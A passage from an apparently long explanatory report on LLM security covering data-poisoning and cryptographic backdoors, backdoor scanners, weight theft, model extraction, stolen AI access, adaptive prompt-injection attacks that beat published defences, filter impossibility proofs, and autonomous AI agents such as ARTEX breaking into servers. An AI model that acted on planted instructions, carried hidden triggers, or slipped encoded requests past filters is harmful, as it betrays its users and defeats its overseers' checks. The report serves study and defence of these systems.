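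Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and a user would notice it at once. They also tested a more dangerous behaviour at a later stage, when developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoned examples taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would need to get poisoned examples into the developer's fine-tuning data, perhaps through a contractor, and few researchers have studied how practical that is.

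The study does not show that anyone can corrupt a commercial chatbot by publishing 250 web pages. The pages would have to be collected for the training set and get through the developer's filters. The backdoor would then have to survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the study did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training do. When the team continued training a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. Models with far more than 13 billion parameters might behave differently, and a complicated behaviour, such as leaking files only in certain circumstances when acting as an agent, might take more examples to teach.

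Defenders also have an advantage here that they lack in most of computer security. The attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents, and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model. How much this helps depends on whether an inspection can find a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The attacker may be the company that trained the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret method of getting any application approved, which it sells to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

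One version of the method uses a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The dishonest firm builds this check into the classifier, which treats part of the application as the message and reads the signature from details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of numbers. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

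The bank could test millions of applications without triggering the backdoor, because finding one that triggers it would mean forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do this, an assumption that secure websites and software updates also rely on. Even a bank that had caught several doctored applications could not use them to make another.

This backdoor is black-box undetectable, which means that nobody can find it by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. A bank that could examine the weights might still notice the signature check. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because no efficient method can tell whether the model has a backdoor, even with the complete model and its training data.

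Goldwasser and colleagues proved that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for two simple kinds of model that rely on randomly chosen internal features. The dishonest firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The tampered numbers look random to anyone without the secret. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), cannot be solved efficiently. The proofs do not cover LLMs, and it is not known whether similar backdoors are possible in other widely used kinds of training.

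Retraining the model may not protect the bank either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive further training. They suggest having the firm prove that it trained the model correctly and used random numbers it could not choose. That might work if the firm supplies only computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also depends on the firm's expertise.

### Backdoors that scanners do find

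Other researchers have become fairly good at finding backdoors. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a suspect model generate text freely, on the theory that it will sometimes repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner then looks for recurring phrases and tests whether they change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

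The scanner depends on the model reproducing the poisoned text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a subtler backdoor, triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for traces of backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. The method ranked the whole vocabulary, and for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. In eight models that the attacker had trained to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but not in the overall ranking.

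These results are consistent with the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a sufficiently capable trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will find. The scanners were looking for backdoors that researchers had planted through ordinary training examples, a method that leaves traces. Someone who poisons web pages cannot control the random numbers used in training or build a signature check into the network. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by data poisoning is unlikely to be fully undetectable to someone with the weights.

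A scan is therefore more useful against some attackers than others. A developer worried about documents from strangers in its training data has good reason to run one, though a clever attacker may still evade it. A bank that distrusts the firm that trained its model cannot take a clean result as proof that the model has no backdoor. If the bank can only query the model, it cannot use a scanner that reads weights, and its position is close to the one in which the signature backdoor is provably undetectable.

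### Stealing the weights

The weights of a commercial LLM are a very large file, and whoever copies the file has the model. A thief can run it without the developer's filters or account checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot revoke the stolen copy the way it could revoke a stolen password. The thief can also use the weights to calculate adversarial examples without relying on a substitute model.

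The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level names the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking organisations.
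- Level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

The scale is useful because a claim that the weights are secure means little until the developer says against whom.

There is little public evidence of attempted thefts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reports that the group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hackers it tracks. This is weak evidence about level 5, since the most capable attackers are also the most likely to go unnoticed. By September, some evidence of targeting had appeared. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese account of a later Google report, describes spies and data thieves targeting companies' own models, training data and prompts.

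### Imitating a model through its answers

A competitor can make a model that behaves somewhat like another developer's, at a fraction of the usual development cost, without obtaining the original weights. It sends the original model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is called distillation, and developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Doing it to someone else's model without permission is often called model extraction.

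Google Threat Intelligence Group reports frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini, Google's LLM. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says that its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning, but it doesn't say how much the sender learned before then.

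Extraction is difficult to prevent because the imitator uses the service much as a paying customer does. The developer has to spot a pattern across thousands of prompts that may each look harmless. The developer can close the accounts responsible, take legal action or alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training, but it would lose customers if the answers stopped being good.

### Hijacking paid access

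Most criminals want to use a model rather than own one. Some use stolen credentials to run models on someone else's account, leaving the victim to pay the bill. The cloud security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking. It is ordinary credential theft and doesn't require a flaw in what the model has learned.

Google published an investigation of stolen AI access on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, and reached $1 million at some companies before the intruders lost access. The intruders usually got in with a stolen credential for a company's cloud account. Some also collected keys that programmers had left in public code.

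Some of the thieves sell what they steal to resellers, which Google calls LLM Mixers. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can profit at its price only by using stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, adds that some sellers promise a free replacement if an AI company blocks the stolen account.

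The trade seems to be growing quickly. Jamie Collier of Google, quoted in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy*, said his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and now saw a real ecosystem. Average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year. These figures come from a company that sells cloud security and describe the cases it investigated, so they don't show how common the problem is among companies generally.

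Hijacking can also lead to other kinds of theft. ITmedia describes an intruder who set up a private AI system inside a victim's cloud account and used it to search the victim's data, at the victim's expense. Stolen access also lets criminals cheaply use the models they need to attack other organisations.

Unlike a flaw in the weights, a stolen key has a simple remedy, because the owner can revoke it. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had revoked their keys. But a company that learns of the theft only from its monthly invoice will be weeks too late, which is a good reason to set a firm spending limit on the account.

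## How far a model can be shown to resist attack

A company cannot tell from a model's weights whether the next planted instruction will work. When a vendor claims that its assistant resists prompt injection, it may mean only that a fixed collection of known attacks failed. It may instead mean that skilled people studied the defence and failed to break it with attacks designed for it, or that there is a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed.

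Claims that a model resists attack differ greatly in strength. Success against known attacks shows little about new ones, and developers may have trained the defence on the same attacks they use to test it. An adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence, is a harder test, but its failure shows only that the attackers did not succeed with the skill, time and computing power they had. A proof of resistance covers every attack of the kind it describes, including those nobody has thought of.

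### Twelve defences against attackers who studied them

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed sets of attacks or against automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

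All the team's attacks repeated one cycle. The attacker proposes a text, observes how the protected system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. The team ran this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to estimate which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM by rewarding it for texts that come closer to success.
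- Search has an LLM rewrite the best earlier attempts, somewhat as a breeder selects the best plants of each generation.
- Human attackers, over 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work. It checked the successes by hand because an automated attacker sometimes got a high score without beating the defence.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages and bookings while exposed to text planted to divert it. Fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 percent of scenarios, but the search succeeded in more than 95 percent. Successful texts often presented the attacker's task as a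 step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the agent takes the extra step in order to fulfil that request.

The 1 percent figure also depended heavily on the model, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injection. Results for two other models show how much the model matters. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each attack succeeded. The fixed attack used one standard text, and the search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

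| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
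| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time even without a defence, so the zeros in its column don't show that any defence works. The search did worse against GPT-5 Mini than against Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would also achieve a high success rate against it, but they did not run one. Against Gemini with spotlighting, the median successful search needed only 14 attempts. PIGuard allowed the fewest successes against Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent.

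Training the model on examples of attacks did no better. Against one such defence, MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and attacks found by the search succeeded 96 percent of the time. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed against every jailbreak in the test. MELON relies on a secret second run of the agent, with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. When protecting a Llama model, it failed in 76 percent of scenarios when the search used no information about MELON and in 95 percent when the search used information about how MELON worked.

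People were the most successful attackers. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. This compares many people with a single run of a program, and automated attackers have improved since. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a different set of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers.

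The attackers in the 2025 study had large computing budgets and could sometimes see a detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally cannot. The study therefore shows that determined attackers can break these defences, but not how often ordinary criminals would manage it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks were bound to fail against them.

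### Which defences held

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) included defences of that kind and gave the attacker much less help. The attacker does not know which defence is in place and learns only how often each planted text succeeds. An LLM studies the earlier attempts, guesses why they worked or failed, and writes a new text. This process usually runs for six rounds. Each text has to work on agents carrying out several requests, since a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

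Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. Filters that had looked strong against fixed attacks were much weaker against an adaptive attacker. When GPT-4o-mini ran the agent, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 28.0 percent of cases. For DataFilter, which uses an LLM to remove injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had added what looked like ordinary billing details with a different account number. None of the added text read like a command, so PIGuard removed nothing and the agent paid the attacker.

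The defences that held best restrict what the agent may do, so they do not have to recognise malicious text. With CaMeL, which checks where the values in each action came from, the adaptive attacker's success rate was zero on GPT-4o-mini and at most 1.8 percent on any of the five models. With ROPE, which also tracks where values come from, the rate was 4.4 percent on GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo and ROPE share some authors, so an independent test would be useful. DRIFT also restricts actions, but it relies partly on an LLM's judgement while the agent is working, and the attacker's success rate against it rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent.

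This protection can reduce the number of ordinary tasks a model completes. When nobody was attacking, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7 percent of tasks without a defence, 59.6 percent with ROPE and 26.3 percent with CaMeL. Progent, another defence that limits actions, only slightly reduced the completion rate on these tasks. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, both models tested with Progent completed fewer than 7 percent.

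Attacks also tended to succeed more often when the user left the agent to find out what to do. A request to change an address to one the user supplies is fully specified, whereas a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets anyone who can edit the list choose the action. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of fully specified cases and 54.2 percent of cases in which the user left the action open. The second figure comes from only four user tasks, but the pattern appeared under most of the prompt-based and filtering defences. As with the stranger's bug report, planted text can pass as ordinary information if the user has asked the agent to act on whatever it finds.

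The choice of model could matter more than the choice of filter. Under adaptive attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence carried out the planted task in 1.8 percent of cases, while GPT-4o-mini did so in at least 15 percent with each of the four filters.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some of their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. In a test of indirect prompt injection, the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 was 0.2 percent with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan designed the test, but the comparisons come from a report by Anthropic, which competes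 with Meta and OpenAI.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows a similar weakness, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The model rarely failed when attackers typed an injection directly into the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. These indirect attacks matter most for an agent that reads other people's documents.

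Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but also that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In separate tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model can therefore be good at resisting injected instructions and still carry out harmful requests from its own user.

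Gray Swan, which is not one of the developers, also publishes a comparison. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the chance of compromise across 15 attacks as 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude models came close behind Gemini. An organisation that switches to a cheaper open model may therefore lose much of its protection.

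Attacks on the same model can also succeed at very different rates in different products. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

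A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the true success rate were 2.3 percent, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still produce no successes about one time in twenty (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result is good evidence that the rate was low for attacks like those in the test, but it does not rule out a rate of 1 percent or the possibility that a new kind of attack would succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its tests of whether the model behaves as intended, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

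Resistance can also get worse from one version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later card in which OpenAI reports that it saw both models' resistance to jailbreaks decline and then changed the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests. An organisation that tested its assistant on an older model would have to test it again after an upgrade.

### Why the number of attempts matters

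A low success rate per attempt may give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (p = 0.01) and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts (k = 100), the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The 1 percent figure is realistic, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives it as the success rate of an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's tests and describes it as a meaningful risk.

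Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan test. The next table compares these and the other published rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
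|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of working in ten scenarios out of a hundred and no chance in the other ninety. The average rate for one attempt is 1 percent. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all ten vulnerable ones, so the overall rate is 10 percent, rather than the 63 percent expected if every scenario had a 1 percent chance per attempt. If the attack always worked in one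 scenario and never in the other ninety-nine, the rate would stay at 1 percent however many times the attacker tried.

An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next text, but the formula gives the hundredth attempt the same chance of success as the first. In one of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking LLM made almost no progress at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The attacker may also be able to practise on a private account with the same product, so that the victim receives only the text that finally worked.

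In the contest, fewer than 1 percent of the submitted texts worked against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, yet at least one contestant beat each challenge. An attacker who has found one working text can send it to thousands of users of the same assistant, so the success rate per attempt may be a poor measure of how many users are at risk.

### Guarantees against small changes

Some image classifiers come with a proof that small enough changes to a picture cannot alter their answer. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer.

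Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

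Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 99 percent of the noisy copies receive the label "panda". The runner-up label can have at most 1 percent, so R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has 3,072 values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly could move each one by just over 5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 before reaching this limit. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the same radius allows less than one step per value.

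The proof works because a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the shifted cloud still overlaps the original one, so the classifier can only give a different answer to most of the new copies if it also gave that answer to many of the old ones. This holds however the classifier works and however clever the attacker is. The system has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of copies, which leaves a small chance of error that its designers can choose. Adding noise raises σ but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p₁.

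Nothing comparable exists for the meaning of a sentence. "Pay this supplier" and "Do not pay this supplier" differ by two words and mean opposite things, while two sentences with no words in common can ask for the same payment. Researchers could represent words as lists of numbers and prove that small changes to those numbers have no effect, or prove that an answer stays the same when a few words are replaced. But someone who plants an instruction in a document can write whole paragraphs, and no guarantee of either kind would cover every way to phrase a malicious request.

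The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same when the input changes slightly, whether or not that answer is right. This suits image recognition, where a picture of a panda should still be labelled a panda after a few pixels change. But an assistant that reads invoices should respond to a small change in an amount or an account number, and it needs a way to decide which changes to trust.

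### What a filter cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method of building fast filters that catch every harmful prompt can work for every possible model. A company that cannot prove anything about its model therefore cannot assume that putting a filter in front of it will stop every attack. Shafi Goldwasser worked on both this proof and the proof that a model's trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor.

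The argument assumes that the filter runs much faster than the LLM and does not have the LLM's weights. This is a natural assumption, because a filter as powerful as the model would take a lot of computing power to run and might itself need a filter. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, and there must be a great many of them. The argument also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a long calculation.

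One such puzzle uses two large prime numbers, p and q, and their product n. The solver receives n, a starting number r and a number of steps t, and has to calculate

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Extra computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before. But whoever chose the primes can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

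With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 40, takes the remainder, 24, and finds that 2²⁴ mod 55 is also 16. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the creator's exponent would still be less than 40. A real puzzle uses primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts, perhaps questions about growing tomatoes, normally chooses at random among likely next words. The attacker uses the hidden digits to make those choices instead. The result is a normal question about tomatoes, and no fast test can tell it from one written with random choices.

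The LLM in the proof can use the innocent program's method of choosing words to work backwards from the question to the digits. It can then run for long enough to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. Because the filter cannot run for long enough to solve the puzzle, it must either let the prompt through or block ordinary questions about tomatoes as well.

A filter might instead reword each prompt to scramble any hidden message. Ball and colleagues show that this also fails if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, can survive the rewording. They prove a related result for filters that check the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. In that proof, though, the harm comes from a message hidden in the answer, and recognising it requires solving a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve.

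The theorem shows that models exist for which filtering fails, not that it fails for any model now on sale, and it gives no estimate of how many real attacks a filter would miss. An ordinary LLM does not search questions about tomatoes for encrypted orders, and an obvious objection is that nobody would build one that did. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for automated financial contracts, in which attackers stole more than $60 million. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it does not make this particular attack likely.

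The result does rule out a filter guaranteed to work with any model the customer connects to it. This matters most to a customer who does not trust the model's developer, because a dishonest developer could build the contrived model on purpose. In further versions of the proof, the model is built to work with the attacker through a secret or public key, and even filters with much more computing time fail.

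A milder form of the same problem let encoded instructions past Grok's filters. A more capable filter could have caught them. But as long as companies choose filters that are cheaper and simpler than the models they protect, attackers can look for messages that the model can interpret but the filter can't.

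## What AI systems do as attackers

An AI agent that can fix a bug in its owner's software can also look for a flaw in a stranger's server and use it to break in. Defenders have long dealt with automated scripts and human intruders, and an agent shares some traits with each.

### Between a script and a person

A script carries out steps that somebody wrote in advance. Criminals use scripts to try one exploit against every address they can find, which costs almost nothing. But if a server responds in a way the script's author did not foresee, the script fails or moves on to the next address. A human intruder can read the response, work out what is unusual about the server and try something else, but only on a few servers at a time and only while awake.

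An agent should be able to both adapt and attack many targets at once, because its LLM can interpret an unexpected response and the attacker can run as many copies as the budget allows. People who regard agents as a new kind of attacker usually argue that they adapt to results, run in many copies, cost little per target and do not tire. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

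There is good evidence that agents adapt. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, read one attacking agent's logs because the agent accidentally put its own working files online. The agent used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes how it changed targets after failing to break into installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent noted that it was stuck, that only 84 installations were online and that probably none were exploitable. It then compared ten families of software by how widely people used them, searched for recently published exploits and chose n8n, a tool for automating office work. The operator had sent a single instruction over a messaging service and had not told the agent to change targets.

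A script could have done this only if its author had planned for it. But the agent's judgement was fairly crude. One reason it gave for choosing the n8n exploit was that 258 people had starred it on a code-sharing site, which is weak evidence that an exploit works.

Agents have also adapted during a successful campaign. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which an attacker's agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. According to The CyberWire, the agents collected thousands of credentials, fixed their own failures and changed internet addresses as they went.

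Attackers could already run many copies of a script, but each copy of an AI system can now work on a different problem. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre says that one operator with such a tool works like a team attacking several targets in parallel, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The centre adds that the software runs without breaks and tries every account and entry point it finds.

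Agents still stop when they run out of instructions, and their operator may be asleep, busy or uninterested when that happens. In a large 2026 campaign against the printing software PaperCut, the attacker sometimes left a compromised organisation alone for days before doing anything more there.

### What a break-in costs

The Dutch centre published a test of an AI attack in November 2026. Its researchers used ARTEX, the penetration-testing framework that criminals have adopted, with a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 that had its safety restrictions removed. They told ARTEX to deface a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, which companies use to store their source code. ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes, and the AI processing cost roughly €2.

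The release had publicly known vulnerabilities, so this was an n-day attack. ARTEX had trouble identifying the exact version, and the 35 minutes do not include the time needed to identify it. In another test, ARTEX got past the login of a deliberately vulnerable training website and defaced it in about a minute for less than €0.20. Both targets ran on isolated virtual machines. The Dutch centre describes the set-up as simple, with one release of the tool, one model and two targets.

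A low price matters most to an attacker who does not care which victims it gets. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

cost per success = c / p

Suppose an AI agent's attempt to break into a server costs €2 and works on one server in 50, so each success costs €100. A skilled person who charges €1,000 per target and succeeds half the time costs €2,000 per success, twenty times as much. The agent's lower cost doesn't help a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry, because a failed attempt there is worth nothing. But a criminal who is happy with any 20 victims could expect to get them by attacking 1,000 servers for €2,000. The real cost would be higher, since the €2 does not include finding the servers, hiding the operator's identity or turning the access into money.

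Other demonstrations have also been cheap. *Dutch cyber officials warn AI accelerating discovery of software vulnerabilities* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) describes a hacker at the security company Hadrian who had an AI system analyse the code of a government website. The system found a flaw that gave access to restricted files, including passwords, and the whole attack cost about €10. The hacker chose what to show a broadcaster, so the demonstration is not evidence of how many websites he could have broken into for the same money.

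The most capable models can find unknown flaws as well as exploit known ones. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview developed working exploits in 72.4 percent of attempts in testing and identified thousands of serious zero-days in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to a select group of companies, for use in defence. According to longform.social, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with Anthropic, found that much older models such as GPT-4o could plan and carry out attacks on simulated company networks, but only with additional software that helped them plan and carried out specialised steps. Better software around a model can therefore improve an attacker's results even if the model stays the same.

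### ARTEX outside the laboratory

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026. YAC News reports that The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. On 8 October the developer stopped publishing the source code and denied any part in the attacks. The developer described ARTEX as a tool for study and for tests that a system's owner has approved. People had already copied the code more than 12,000 times, and modified versions now circulate under other names.

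ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects the framework to one and types a goal in ordinary language. A series of agents then explores the network, looks for flaws and leaked passwords, breaks in and collects data. Attackers mostly choose Chinese models such as DeepSeek because they are cheap and capable and have few visible restrictions, according to the FBI alert described in the Dutch news report *Hacken zonder vakkennis* (Welingelichte Kringen). An American developer will not stop these attacks by blocking criminals from its own models. Several Dutch authorities also said in a joint statement, reported in Blik op Nieuws' *AI versnelt en vergroot de dreiging*, that attackers can already do this with existing, easily available models.

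The FBI found that in some attacks, the attackers went from first exploring the network to having administrator rights in under three hours. People with little technical knowledge ran several attacks at once. The victims include banks, governments, hospitals and law firms. In South Korea, attackers took personal data from at least seven financial companies, some of which had not required a second proof of identity at login. Another campaign, against the American software company ConnectWise, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Microsoft attributes that campaign to a group it links to the Chinese state, so amateurs are not the only people using ARTEX.

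Many of these break-ins began with a simple security lapse. The security company Barracuda had given an AI supplier a key to its cloud systems for a project and never revoked it, so whoever hacked the supplier in October could take it. The UK's NCSC has investigated several incidents involving autonomous tools since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools mainly guessed weak passwords and misused poorly protected interfaces. They did not depend on new flaws, or even on known but unpatched ones.

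The Dutch centre says that attackers use AI tools of this kind in most current incidents, though it can be hard to tell which tool an intruder used. In the September breach of DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes, investigators concluded that the intruder had probably used ARTEX because they had created an account named after it and left files numbered in its format. A more careful intruder would leave less evidence. The Dutch centre also describes the results of real attacks as mixed.

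### Attacks that people ordered

When a person uses AI to break in, the share of the work left to that person varies widely.

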